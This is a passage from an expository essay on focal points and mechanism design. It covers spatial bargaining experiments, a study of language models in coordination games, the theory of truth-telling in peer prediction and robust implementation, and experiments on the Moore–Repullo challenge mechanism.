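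The Bargaining Table, a related game, shows how much such cues can help. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board scattered with disks of different values. Each player privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it. With five disks there are 32 equilibria, one for each way of dividing them up, and the players disagree about which is best. But the board suggests the obvious rule of giving each disk to the player whose square is closer.

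*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* recalculates the results of an earlier study in which 93 university students played this game. The table shows the students' total payoffs across the games, and the payoffs when a fixed rule or a language model plays against them. The disks were worth 104 in total, and the last column is calculated from the joint payoffs.

| Players | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint payoff | Share of disk value on which they agreed |
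|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students on both sides | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 64% |
| Player 1 follows the "closest player" rule | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 74% |
| Player 2 follows the "closest player" rule | 38.5 | 37.3 | 75.7 | 81% |
| Player 1 claims everything | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 47% |
| Player 2 claims everything | −10.6 | 40.2 | 29.6 | 49% |
| Both claim everything | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 | 0% |
| A language model is player 1 | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 70% |
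| A language model is player 2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 | 71% |

The students agreed on more of the value than they would have by tossing a coin for each disk, which would have produced agreement on about half. A partner who always followed the spatial cue would have raised both sides' earnings. But a player who ignored the cue and claimed everything would have earned more than one who respected it (37.5 against 31.7 as player 1), because the students gave away nearly half of the value anyway. That gain would have come at the students' expense, and if both players had claimed everything, both would have lost money.

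In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) report that 35% to 63% of players claimed every disc, depending on the game, and that more than half did so in only four games. Players were more likely to claim discs near them than discs further away. Some players did not take the advantage the layout gave them, which is harder to explain if people treat cues simply as permission to take more.

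People also weigh spatial cues against other ideas about what makes a good agreement. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players negotiate in real time until a deadline, and in some games placed the objects so that the cue pointed towards an unequal or wasteful division. Players strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions with as little inequality as possible. When people can talk, such a cue therefore probably matters most when several divisions are equally fair and efficient.

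### Language models and people find different things obvious

Researchers have begun to test language models on these games, which helps show how far focal points depend on a shared background. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* asked more than 20 models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, with 90 runs per question and the options in three different orders. The main comparison pooled the answers of seven open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, so it does not cover today's strongest systems. The pooled models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions when the task was to guess or coordinate.

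The individual questions show why. One Nottingham question offered "win champagne", "win chocolate", "win money", "win nothing" and "win a trophy". People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, so two randomly chosen people would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. On another question, people chose Florida from a list of four American states and Ontario, while the models tended to choose whatever came first. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000 in some conditions, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

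Longer reasoning did not help OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option, even though the order was random. People and models also coordinated poorly with each other. When half the answers in a sample came from people and half from GPT-oss-120B, the "coordinate" score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Two groups can each have a focal point and still fail to coordinate with each other if those points differ, much as Schelling's later students would have failed to meet his earlier ones at Grand Central.

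### Can an outsider's advice create a focal point?

A mechanism's instructions are a kind of recommendation. "Report the true grade" recommends an equilibrium to each agent and informs them that the others have received the same advice. The language-model study similarly tested prompts that recommended a way of choosing. One recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. Another listed, in order of priority, four properties that can make an option stand out. A third told the models that they and their partner came from the city where the original experiment took place. The table gives the "coordinate" scores within two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

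| Advice | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Choose the odd one out | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Use four ranked properties | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Choose as a local would | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| *People, without advice* | *1.85* | *1.85* | *2.18* | *2.18* |

Only one piece of advice, to choose as a local would, raised all four scores. The ranked list gave the most detailed guidance but lowered three of them. The models had to decide which option was "central" or "extreme", and they could decide differently. The advice to find the odd one out worked well on questions with a clear answer. For example, models given this advice almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian province on its list. Advice seems to help when everyone who follows it ends up at the same option.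 Inspectors who follow an instruction to report the true grade will give the same report if they see the same grade, but those who follow an instruction to report a "fair" or "reasonable" grade may not.

Advice also has to work when people's interests conflict. Consider two drivers at a crossing with a traffic light. Each does best to obey the light if the other does, but the driver facing red has to wait while the other goes. Suppose the driver who goes gets M, the one who waits gets a smaller amount, n, and both get nothing if both go or both wait. As with p-dominance, the best choice depends on how confident one driver is in the other. Waiting at a red light is best only if the driver believes the other will go with probability at least M/(M + n).

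| Payoff to the favoured driver, and to the one who waits | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1.01 and 1 | 50.2% |
| 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% |

The skyscraper experiments suggest that even a 1% difference in payoffs matters, though by this calculation it hardly should. Perhaps the difference gives players a second basis for choosing and makes them wonder whether their partner will use it. When players' interests conflict strongly, the one who gets the worse deal must also be very confident in the other before it makes sense to accept it.

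### From matching games to inspectors

The two inspectors, like the players in Mehta's matching games, don't care what they agree on, so a shared label should guide their choices well. Larger fees should strengthen its effect.

Suppose a seller offers the first inspector a small bonus if both overstate the grade, while a buyer offers the second the same bonus if both report it correctly. The inspectors then face the same problem as the people choosing between skyscrapers. Their fees still give them a strong reason to agree, but the experiments suggest that they would often fail to. A designer would see more disagreement, and could not assume that the inspectors would still coordinate on the truth just because the bonuses were small. Coordinating on the lie would be hard for the same reason. If the bonus were eight times the fee, the first inspector would need to be 90% confident that the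 second would be honest before reporting honestly.

A different danger arises if the seller pays both inspectors. Their interests agree again, but they can now earn more by agreeing on a lie than by following the instruction to tell the truth. People generally do well at finding the best-paid equilibrium when they have no conflict of interest, so the inspectors may ignore the instruction. The designer is better off if several lies are equally profitable. Suppose a good is grade 2 and the seller gives each inspector a bonus equal to the fee for any overstatement on which they agree. Grades 3, 4, 5 and 6 then each pay 2, while the truth pays 1. If nothing distinguished the four lies, two inspectors choosing among them at random would match a quarter of the time and earn 0.5 on average, so team reasoners would tell the truth. But Faillo and colleagues' results suggest that some people would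 still try for the higher payoff, and grade 6 stands out from the other lies because it is the top of the scale.

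## Why would a natural reference report make truth-telling focal?

A designer who asks people for the truth and plans on getting it assumes that they will play the truthful equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, shows that a designer can replace any mechanism with a direct one at no loss, in every setting, only if they judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The proof uses agents who, like the two inspectors, can coordinate on moving every report the same number of places round the scale.

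In that example, adding a message solves the problem. The agents prefer the extra message to any lie, and once they have ruled out lying, they prefer the truth to the extra message. Whitmeyer also shows that payments can leave truth as the only equilibrium when agents have independent private information. Neither remedy works for the inspectors, who see the same grade and care only about money.

Their designer needs some other reason to expect the truth. A reference report is the report against which a mechanism compares, fines or scores other reports. It is a natural reference report if agents can predict it without prior agreement. The argument that truth is such a report runs as follows:

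1. The agents all know the truth, and each knows that the others know it.
2. The messages have ordinary meanings, so "grade 4" means grade 4 to everyone.
3. The mechanism compares each agent's report with another agent's and rewards agreement.
4. No one has agreed on a lie.
5. The truth is therefore the report that each agent can best predict, and each does best to give it.

This works even if nobody is honest by temperament. An inspector who would lie for money still reports grade 4 if she expects her colleague to.

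Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, come closest to stating that a natural reference report makes truth-telling focal. They write that where truthful answers form an equilibrium, one might naturally argue that this equilibrium is focal, because agents see a question and answer it. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, add that using a shared code requires far more coordination than telling the truth.

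### How much confidence does truth require?

Suppose a saboteur adds a bonus of g to each inspector's usual fee of 1 whenever the two agree on a wrong grade, so a matched lie pays 1 + g. The first inspector believes that the second will tell the truth with probability q and will otherwise follow one of K equally likely lying conventions. No two conventions ever give the same grade to the same good. For example, one convention moves every grade one place round the scale, and another moves every grade two places.

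Truth earns the first inspector q on average. Any one lie pays only if the second inspector has picked the same convention, which happens with probability (1 − q)/K. Truth is therefore better than that lie when q > (1 − q)(1 + g)/K, or

q/(1 − q) > (1 + g)/K.

The threshold is q = (1 + g)/(K + 1 + g). Each good has only five wrong grades, so K can't exceed 5. With K = 5 and a bonus equal to the fee, the threshold is 2/7, and an inspector should tell the truth even if she thinks her colleague will probably lie. If one lie stands out, so that K = 1, the threshold rises to 2/3.

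| Bonus for a matched lie | Five equally likely lies | Two equally likely lies | One obvious lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Equal to the fee | 29% | 50% | 67% |
| Four times the fee | 50% | 71% | 83% |

The number of lies that seem plausible matters, not the number the scale allows. If half of all liars would report whichever grade is best for the seller, an inspector who also reports that grade matches half the liars, just as if K were 2. A longer scale therefore helps the designer only if it spreads the liars out. Experience can also undo the protection, because inspectors who grade many goods together may learn which lie the other favours, and K then falls towards 1.

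With no bonus, the required confidence can be tiny. Suppose the six grades are equally common, and a dishonest inspector is equally likely to use any of the 719 codes that swap the grades around. The formula doesn't apply directly because many of these codes agree on particular goods, but a similar calculation shows that truth is the best choice if q is more than 1 in 720, which is when truth is more likely than any other single code.

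### Truth as a tie-breaker

Kamble and colleagues need this kind of tie-breaking. Their mechanism pays people for agreeing, and pays more when agreement on an answer is rare, with a reward inversely proportional to the square root of how often two people agree on it. With enough tasks, truth-telling earns people almost as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, but every relabelling equilibrium earns them exactly as much as truth-telling. Kamble and colleagues consider relabelling unlikely in practice because it takes extra coordination and brings no real benefit. They add that a few reports from trusted people would reveal the code if relabelling did happen. Their argument that relabelling brings no benefit holds only while agents have no stake in what the designer does with the reports. Inspectors whom a seller pays to overstate grades do have such a stake.

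*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) calls truth "after all a focal point" and builds this into its model of one agent who holds evidence and can hide it but not forge it. The model assumes "truth-leaning", which means that the agent reveals the whole truth when hiding evidence would earn the same, and that there is a minute chance the agent reveals it regardless.

In one of their examples, a dean wants to pay each professor what the professor is worth. A fifth of professors have only good news to show and are worth 102. One in twenty has both good and bad news and is worth 42. A quarter have only bad news and are worth 30, and half have no news and are worth 60. The average worth is 60. In one equilibrium nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean suspects that anyone who shows good news is probably also hiding bad news. Truth-leaning rules out this suspicion.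 If the dean expects nobody to show good news, the rare professor who does so has only good news, so the dean should pay 102. Professors with only good news would then show it, so showing nothing is no longer an equilibrium.

Truth-telling is much easier to support here than in the inspectors' case, because the professor can't invent good news and doesn't have to match anyone. A tiny chance of honesty is therefore enough for silence to unravel. When the bonus equals the fee, an inspector who faces an obvious lie needs to be two-thirds confident that her colleague is honest.

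### Do the words matter, and can the designer prevent an agreement?

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested what happens when messages lose their ordinary meanings. In their experiment, two workers each reported whether they were a beginner or an expert. If both always claimed to be experts, they earned more than by being honest, at the expense of a third participant who stood in for the designer. Some workers typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", while others faced the same payoffs but typed "Option A" or "Option B".

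Beginners chose the truthful option 20% of the time with the neutral labels and 65% with the meaningful ones. Meaningful labels also made it 39 percentage points less likely that both workers would play as experts when at least one was not. In another version with neutral labels, the researchers added a third option that made the false claim slightly risky. The effect was much smaller, at 11 points, and not statistically significant.

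Brown and colleagues attribute the effect of the labels to a dislike of lying, and the payoffs support this explanation. In the two-option game, a beginner's report affected only the other participants' earnings, so she had no need to predict what the other worker would say. The experiment therefore shows that wording changes what people report, but not that it helps them coordinate. Wording could still help the inspectors indirectly, because an inspector who knows that most people avoid outright false statements has a reason to set q higher than she would for a choice between unlabelled buttons.

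The premise that no one has agreed on a lie is harder for a designer to influence through payments. Jurca and Faltings (2009) prove in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that no payment scheme makes honesty the only equilibrium when agents report 0 or 1 and can coordinate before they observe anything.

The proof uses plans in which some agents always report 1 and the rest always report 0. If "everyone reports 0" is not an equilibrium, an agent must gain by reporting 1 when nobody else does. Now let one agent always report 1. That agent would not gain by switching back, so if this plan isn't an equilibrium either, one of the agents reporting 0 must gain by switching. Each time this step is repeated, one more agent always reports 1. The process either stops at an equilibrium or ends with everyone reporting 1, which is also an equilibrium because nobody wants to change.

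Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that an uninformative equilibrium exists whenever the payment rule, treated as a game in which nobody has private information, has a Nash equilibrium. Any such game with finitely many players and reports has one if players can randomise. A designer can make it harder for inspectors to agree on an uninformative plan, perhaps by choosing inspectors who have never met, but can't remove every such plan.

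### When the exact truth is harder to match than a crude answer

In the ESP game, an online game for labelling pictures, two players score points by typing the same word. Waggoner and Chen imagine a player who recognises a woodcock but may type "bird" because her partner might not know the species. Honest answers are even less likely to match when the truth is vague. Two honest inspectors rating a good out of 100 might choose 71 and 74, while two lazy ones could both choose 100.

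One reply is that "bird" is also true. Waggoner and Chen treat truthfulness as a matter of degree. On 2 August, "it is August" and "it is summer" are both accurate, though "summer" is less specific. To count as answering by season, a person must also say "summer" on every other summer day. When people give less specific answers, the designer loses detail but not accuracy, and can limit the loss by offering only categories that everyone can tell apart, such as six well-defined grades instead of a mark out of 100.

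The reply doesn't cover crude answers that have nothing to do with the question. Waggoner and Chen point out that ticking (a) throughout a multiple-choice questionnaire may be easier than answering it. If people expect this of each other, "(a)" is the obvious lie in the threshold formula.

### When each agent knows the truth but not what the other knows

An event is common knowledge if, whenever it happens, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Waggoner and Chen study output agreement, in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. They prove that it always has an equilibrium in which both people answer correctly on the basis of their common knowledge, but their answers may leave out what each person knows privately.

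The central example has three states of the world, which can be illustrated with two inspectors checking goods that are sound, slightly flawed or badly flawed. They must pass or fail each item and earn 1 if they agree. The first inspector can tell whether an item is flawed but not how badly. The second notices only bad flaws.

| True state | Probability | Correct report | What the first inspector sees | What the second inspector sees |
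|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | pass | sound | no bad flaw |
| Slightly flawed | 35% | fail | flawed | no bad flaw |
| Badly flawed | 25% | fail | flawed | bad flaw |

Suppose each inspector starts by planning to give the more likely answer. When the second inspector sees no bad flaw, the good is sound with probability 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so he plans to pass it. When the first sees a flaw, the chance that it is only slight, and that the second will therefore pass the good, is 0.35/0.60, or 58%. She does better to pass flawed goods too. The second then expects her to pass everything, so he passes everything as well.

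They end up passing even the badly flawed goods, which both know should fail. All they commonly know is that 60% of goods are flawed, but even that would have given a better answer, since it makes "fail" the better uninformative report. Waggoner and Chen note that the example can be made arbitrarily bad, with both people always giving an answer that is almost never right.

The kind of question matters. Suppose the inspectors instead report a number, where 1 means flawed and 0 means sound, and lose money in proportion to the square of the gap between their reports. Each then does best to report the number they expect from the other. Waggoner and Chen prove that this reasoning always leads to the average implied by common knowledge. Here both inspectors would report 0.6 for every good, which is accurate for the stock as a whole but gives no information about any particular good.

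The natural-reference argument avoids this objection only because it assumes so much about what the inspectors know. When a good is badly flawed, both inspectors know that it should fail. But the first doesn't know that the second knows, and that is enough to start the chain of reasoning that leads to "pass". The two inspectors who can see all six grades, and know this about each other, don't have this problem.

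Changing the payment rule does not solve the problem in general. Waggoner and Chen prove that, without assumptions about who knows what, no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by deviating, that reveals more than common knowledge. In their proof, one player has more information than everyone else. The others behave the same way whatever her extra information is, so a report that is best for her in one case is equally good in another, and she has no strict incentive to report the two cases differently.

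### When people see more than they can report

Even a clear instruction can fail if people must reduce detailed impressions to a few categories. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) consider students who grade an essay as high or low and earn 1 for agreeing. Each student's impression is a number, the sum of the essay's quality and the student's own error, both of which follow a standard normal distribution.

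Suppose the teacher says to report "high" for any impression above 0.1. A student whose impression is 0.11 should then say "high". But she knows her impression probably includes some upward error, so her best guess of a classmate's impression is only half of her own. She puts the chance that the classmate's impression is above 0.1 at 48%, so she expects to do better by saying "low". The same is true for every student whose impression is between 0.1 and 0.2.

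If only the students closest to the line switch, the effective cut-off might move to 0.13. Those just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch, and the cut-off might move to 0.16. The cut-off keeps rising until everyone reports "low". A cut-off below zero drifts down until everyone reports "high". A cut-off of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but Frongillo and colleagues show that it is unstable, because any small error starts the drift. This drift doesn't appear in the usual analysis, which assumes that students see only "high" or "low". A student who sees "high" then expects a classmate to agree 64% of the time, so honesty looks safe.

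This objection is serious because most real judgements contain more detail than the form has room for. But it applies only when the judgements also contain private error. If both students had the same impression of each essay, and knew it, they could follow any cut-off without risk of disagreeing. Inspectors are therefore safer with grades that depend on something both can check, such as whether a valve leaks, than with grades that depend on degrees of wear.

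As another remedy, Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and converting it to two categories afterwards. Combined with a more elaborate way of scoring agreement, this gives the designer a wider choice of stable cut-offs.

### Can truth survive a few biased agents?

So far, each agent has known what the other wants. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) studies what happens if there is a small chance that someone is biased. Two investigators can each pay a cost to find out whether a defendant is guilty, and the designer wants to convict only the guilty. If the investigators earn the same fee for agreeing on either verdict, and the fee is large enough, truth-telling is an equilibrium.

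Even a remote possibility of bias can destroy the truthful equilibrium. Suppose there is a long list of possible circumstances, numbered from 0, each slightly less likely than the one before. The first investigator is a friend of the defendant only in circumstance 0, where she reports "innocent" whatever the evidence. The second investigator can't tell circumstance 0 from 1. In either, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that he is working with the friend, so he also reports "innocent". The first investigator can't tell circumstance 1 from 2. In either, she thinks it more likely than not that the second is in the position just described, so she reports "innocent" too. The same reasoning applies to each later circumstance in turn, so however unlikely the friendship is, the only equilibrium is for both to report "innocent" every time.

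Pei and Strulovici stop this by having the designer acquit unless both investigators report "guilty", and pay more for agreement on "guilty" than on "innocent". Suppose 40% of defendants are guilty, an investigation costs 1, and each investigator earns 8 if they agree on "guilty", 2 if they agree on "innocent" and nothing if they disagree.

Assume for now that nobody reports "guilty" about an innocent defendant. An investigator can then either investigate and tell the truth or report "innocent" without looking. The two reports differ only when the defendant is guilty. In that case, truth earns 8 if the other investigator is truthful, and "innocent" earns 2 if the other isn't. If the other is truthful with probability p, the average gain from investigating is 0.4 × [8p − 2(1 − p)], which exceeds the cost of 1 when p is above 45%. Truth is therefore p-dominant in this restricted game with p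 = 0.45, so an investigator should be truthful even if she thinks it slightly more likely that the other is not.

That small margin limits the damage from the defendant's friend. The second investigator now gives up on the truth only if he is less than 45% confident that the first is honest. For this to happen, circumstance 1 must be less than 9/11 as likely as circumstance 0, circumstance 2 less than 9/11 as likely as circumstance 1, and so on. These probabilities fall so quickly that the affected circumstances together are at most 5.5 times as likely as the friendship. If one investigator in a thousand is a friend, at most 5.5 cases in a thousand go wrong. The full proof uses a theorem by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris to cover every small change of this kind, including those that don't form such a list.

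The assumption that nobody accuses the innocent still needs support. An investigator who badly wants a conviction can't get one alone, because a single report of "innocent" is enough to acquit. If the others are honest, she gains nothing by accusing an innocent defendant and loses the fee for agreement.

A biased investigator who can't investigate is more troublesome, since she can't tell which defendants are innocent and may accuse them all. Pei and Strulovici add a third message for her, in effect a confession that she is biased towards conviction. It affects the verdict in the same way as "guilty", but pays her a fee unless the other investigator reports "guilty". Fees of 20 for a confession, 24 for agreement on "innocent" and 29 for agreement on "guilty" would work here. The other investigator reports "guilty" at most 40% of the time, so always confessing earns her at least 60% of 20,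 or 12, while always reporting "guilty" earns at most 40% of 29, or 11.6. Protecting against this bias is expensive compared with an investigation, which costs only 1.

These results show that truth-telling can survive small changes once people expect it, but they don't show that people will expect it. In the published version, Pei and Strulovici (2024) point out that always reporting "guilty" is also p-dominant with p below one half, and in the full game rather than a restricted one. Truth-telling can't also be p-dominant with p below one half in the full game, because a player who thought the two equilibria equally likely would have to strictly prefer each to the other. The designer is relying on the investigators to assume that nobody calls an innocent person guilty, as the ordinary meanings of the words would lead them to expect.

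The investigators' pay gives them a reason to reconsider being honest. With the simpler fees of 2 and 8, they earn 3.4 each on average after costs if they are honest, but 8 each if they both ignore the evidence and always report "guilty". Pei and Strulovici prove that the designer cannot remove this kind of problem by adding more messages. If the investigators' preferences don't depend on whether the defendant is guilty, every finite mechanism has an equilibrium in which neither investigates.

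## What changes when agents see and can challenge earlier reports?

When the inspectors report in order, the second does best to copy the first. She no longer has to predict his report, so it no longer matters that the truth is the easiest report to predict. The first inspector therefore chooses the reference report by himself, and if he wants to lie, he doesn't need an agreement or even a colleague who would lie on her own initiative.

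Suppose again that a seller adds a bonus of g to the fee of 1 for a matched lie. The first inspector no longer has to consider how likely his colleague is to be honest. He earns 1 for the truth and 1 + g for a lie, so any bonus makes lying more profitable. The seller could save money by bribing only him, because the second inspector would copy the lie for her ordinary fee.

Adding stages helps the designer only if later moves punish a false first report and spare a true one. The second inspector can't do this if she cares only about money, because her payoffs are the same whether the first report is true or false. The designer needs someone whose interests depend on the truth, such as a buyer who will use the good.

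### A challenge that tests the truth

Moore and Repullo's mechanism relies on such a person. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested a simple version. A buyer and a seller sign a contract before they learn whether a good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer. They want to split the value equally, which means a price of 35 or 10. Both will learn the value, but a court can't verify it, so the contract can depend only on what they say and do. It has three stages:

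1. **Announcement.** The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. **Challenge.** If the seller accepts the announcement, they trade at 35 after "high" or 10 after "low". If she challenges it, the buyer immediately pays a fine of 25.
3. **Counter-offer.** After a challenge, the buyer can still buy the good, at 75 if he announced "high" or 25 if he announced "low". If he buys, the seller receives this price and his fine. If he refuses, there is no trade and the seller pays a fine of 25 too.

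The table gives the buyer's payoff, then the seller's.

| What happens | Good worth 70 | Good worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| "High", challenge, buyer accepts counter-offer | −30, 100 | −80, 100 |
| "High", challenge, buyer rejects counter-offer | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |
| "Low", no challenge | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts counter-offer | 20, 50 | −30, 50 |
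| "Low", challenge, buyer rejects counter-offer | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |

Backward induction starts with the last decision, which is the buyer's choice to accept or reject the counter-offer. Rejecting always leaves him with −25. Accepting is better only if he announced "low" and the good is worth 70, in which case he ends up with 20. The counter-offer of 25 tests his announcement because it lies between the good's two possible values, so only a buyer who has lied about a valuable good does better by accepting.

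The seller can foresee this. If the buyer falsely announces "low", challenging earns her 50 instead of 10. If he tells the truth, he will reject the counter-offer, so challenging earns her −25 instead of 10 or 35. So she challenges only a false "low", and the buyer can foresee that. If the good is worth 70, he earns 35 by announcing "high" and 20 by announcing "low". If it is worth 20, he earns 10 by announcing "low" and −15 by announcing "high". Truth-telling is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, so in theory the designer doesn't need truth to be focal.

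But the game has other Nash equilibria. Suppose the good is worth 70. In one equilibrium, the buyer announces "low" and plans to reject any counter-offer, and the seller doesn't challenge him because she would lose 25. The buyer then earns 60 and the seller 10. In another, the seller plans to challenge every announcement, including a truthful "high", so the buyer does best by announcing "low" and accepting the counter-offer, which gives him 20 and her 50.

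Subgame perfection rules out both equilibria because each depends on a plan that would leave the person who carried it out worse off. The buyer would give up 45 by rejecting the counter-offer after a lie, and the seller would give up 60 by challenging a truthful "high". Experiments have since found behaviour much like that in each equilibrium.

### Why slight doubt matters

The solution assumes that each party knows the value and knows that the other knows it. In 2012, Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto and Olivier Tercieux showed that an arbitrarily small departure from this assumption can undermine the mechanism. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the argument with the same prices and fines.

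Suppose the two values are equally likely, each party sees a separate signal of the value that is wrong with a small probability ε, and both always act honestly on their signals. A buyer with a low signal announces "low", and the seller challenges him. He concludes that she saw a high signal. His signal and hers are equally likely to be the wrong one, so he now expects the good to be worth 45, the average of 70 and 20. He would rather buy it at 25 than refuse, because buying raises his expected payoff from −25 to −5.

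A seller with a low signal can exploit this. If she challenges an honest "low", the buyer will think she saw a high signal and accept the counter-offer, so she earns 50 instead of 10. Honest play by both parties is therefore not an equilibrium. More accurate signals don't help. They make conflicts rarer, but a challenge still convinces the buyer that the two signals conflict, and conflicting signals cancel out whether each is right 90% or 99.99% of the time.

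Doubt about the good's value also makes it easier to sustain a lie in equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, a buyer who knew that the good was worth 70 would accept the counter-offer. But a buyer with only a signal could take the challenge as evidence that his signal was wrong and reject the counter-offer. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because he never expected a challenge. The seller then has no reason to challenge, and the buyer gets valuable goods for 10. Aghion and colleagues doubted that people in their experiment would hold such beliefs.

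They paid more attention to an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. When signals are wrong 5% of the time and people care only about money, buyers in this equilibrium always announce their signals honestly. Sellers with low signals still challenge 28.5% of "low" announcements, and buyers with low signals reject 53% of counter-offers, so the parties pay fines and lose trades.

### Buyers who feared a challenge to the truth

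Aghion and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2009 with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student played ten rounds with perfect information and ten in which signals were wrong either 5% or 10% of the time. No buyer met the same seller more than once under the same conditions, so pairs couldn't develop a private code. The researchers designed the game to need only two steps of backward induction because earlier experiments had shown that people struggle in mechanisms with many more stages.

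With perfect information, the later stages worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of false "low" announcements and only 4.1% of truthful "high" ones, and buyers who had lied accepted more than 90% of counter-offers. Even so, buyers announced "low" for 30.8% of the valuable goods. At these challenge rates, a buyer would have earned about 32.5 on average by telling the truth and about 22.6 by lying. Experience helped some buyers, but not all. In the last five rounds, 60.9% never lied and 17.2% lied every time.

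To find out why, the researchers ran longer sessions with 90 more people and paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do. The table compares buyers' average predictions about valuable goods with the sellers' actual choices. The last two rows follow from the payoffs above.

| | Buyers' average prediction | Sellers' actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge to a truthful "high" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
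| Chance of a challenge to a false "low" | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Buyer's average payoff from truth | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Buyer's average payoff from lying | 36.5 | 26.0 |

Buyers overestimated the danger of telling the truth and underestimated the danger of lying. Either mistake alone would have made lying look better on average. Fear of being challenged after telling the truth had a strong effect because the penalty was large. A buyer who was certain that the seller would challenge a lie could still get 20 by lying, but he would end up with −25 if he told the truth and she challenged it. He would do better to lie if he thought the chance of her challenging the truth was above 25%.

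Such a fear can persist because a buyer who always lies never learns how sellers respond to the truth. About 27% of the people in the longer sessions lied in all of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall, and they told 64% of all the lies. Aghion and colleagues note that this pattern fits a "self-confirming" equilibrium, in which a mistaken belief survives because the player's own choices never test it. The buyer lies, the seller challenges and the buyer accepts the counter-offer, as in the Nash equilibrium in which the seller plans to challenge every report.

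To test whether fear caused the lies, the researchers removed the seller's power to challenge a "high" announcement. With perfect information, the lying rate fell by 15.6 percentage points. It was only 7.1% among people who played this version after ten rounds with noisy signals. This is good evidence that fear caused many of the lies. But the simpler mechanism suits only some problems. It works here because only the buyer's preferences depend on the state, so the seller has nothing of her own to report.

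These failures don't look like coordination on a lie. Sellers challenged nearly every lie, and a buyer who lied and then accepted the counter-offer was giving up 15 as insurance against a worse loss. Truth was also the obvious announcement. Aghion and colleagues had set the price at half the announced value partly to make the truthful equilibrium salient. But a focal point helps people predict what others will report, and these buyers instead had to predict whether a seller would make a challenge that would cost her 60.

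Buyers who told the truth about a valuable good still believed 73% of the time that a lie would have paid more, compared with 79% for buyers who lied. The mechanism's intended financial incentives therefore can't explain most of the honesty in these sessions. Some of it probably came from a dislike of lying.

Small doubts about the value made matters worse, as the theory had suggested.

| | Perfect signals | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
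|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announced "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who accepted the counter-offer after "low" | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

In separate sessions, signals were wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%. Lies were about as common as in the 5% sessions, but unjustified challenges to "low" were about half as common, at 10.3%.

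The third and fourth rows support the 2012 argument. Sellers began to challenge honest "low" announcements, and some buyers paid up. The lies are harder to explain, because buyers are honest in equilibrium if everyone cares only about money. Aghion and colleagues show that lies can return if buyers resent being challenged and are willing to lose a little to hurt the seller. But sellers still challenged more than 85% of lies, so lying remained a losing strategy. Buyers' beliefs changed more than sellers' behaviour. The share of buyers who thought a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42.4% with perfect signals to 25.4% with noise. The share who thought a seller would never challenge a truthful "high" also fell, from 48.1% to 36.1%, although noise gives sellers no reason to make such a challenge. Even with challenges to "high" ruled out, the lying rate was 27% with 10% noise among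 people who had already played ten rounds with perfect signals.

Maskin suggested to the researchers that people who design their own contract might discuss how to play it, which could calm these fears. Discussion would be riskier with the two inspectors, who could use it to agree on a lie. A buyer and seller have less opportunity to collude because they divide a fixed value, so one party's gain from a false price is the other's loss.

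### Buyers who punished justified challenges

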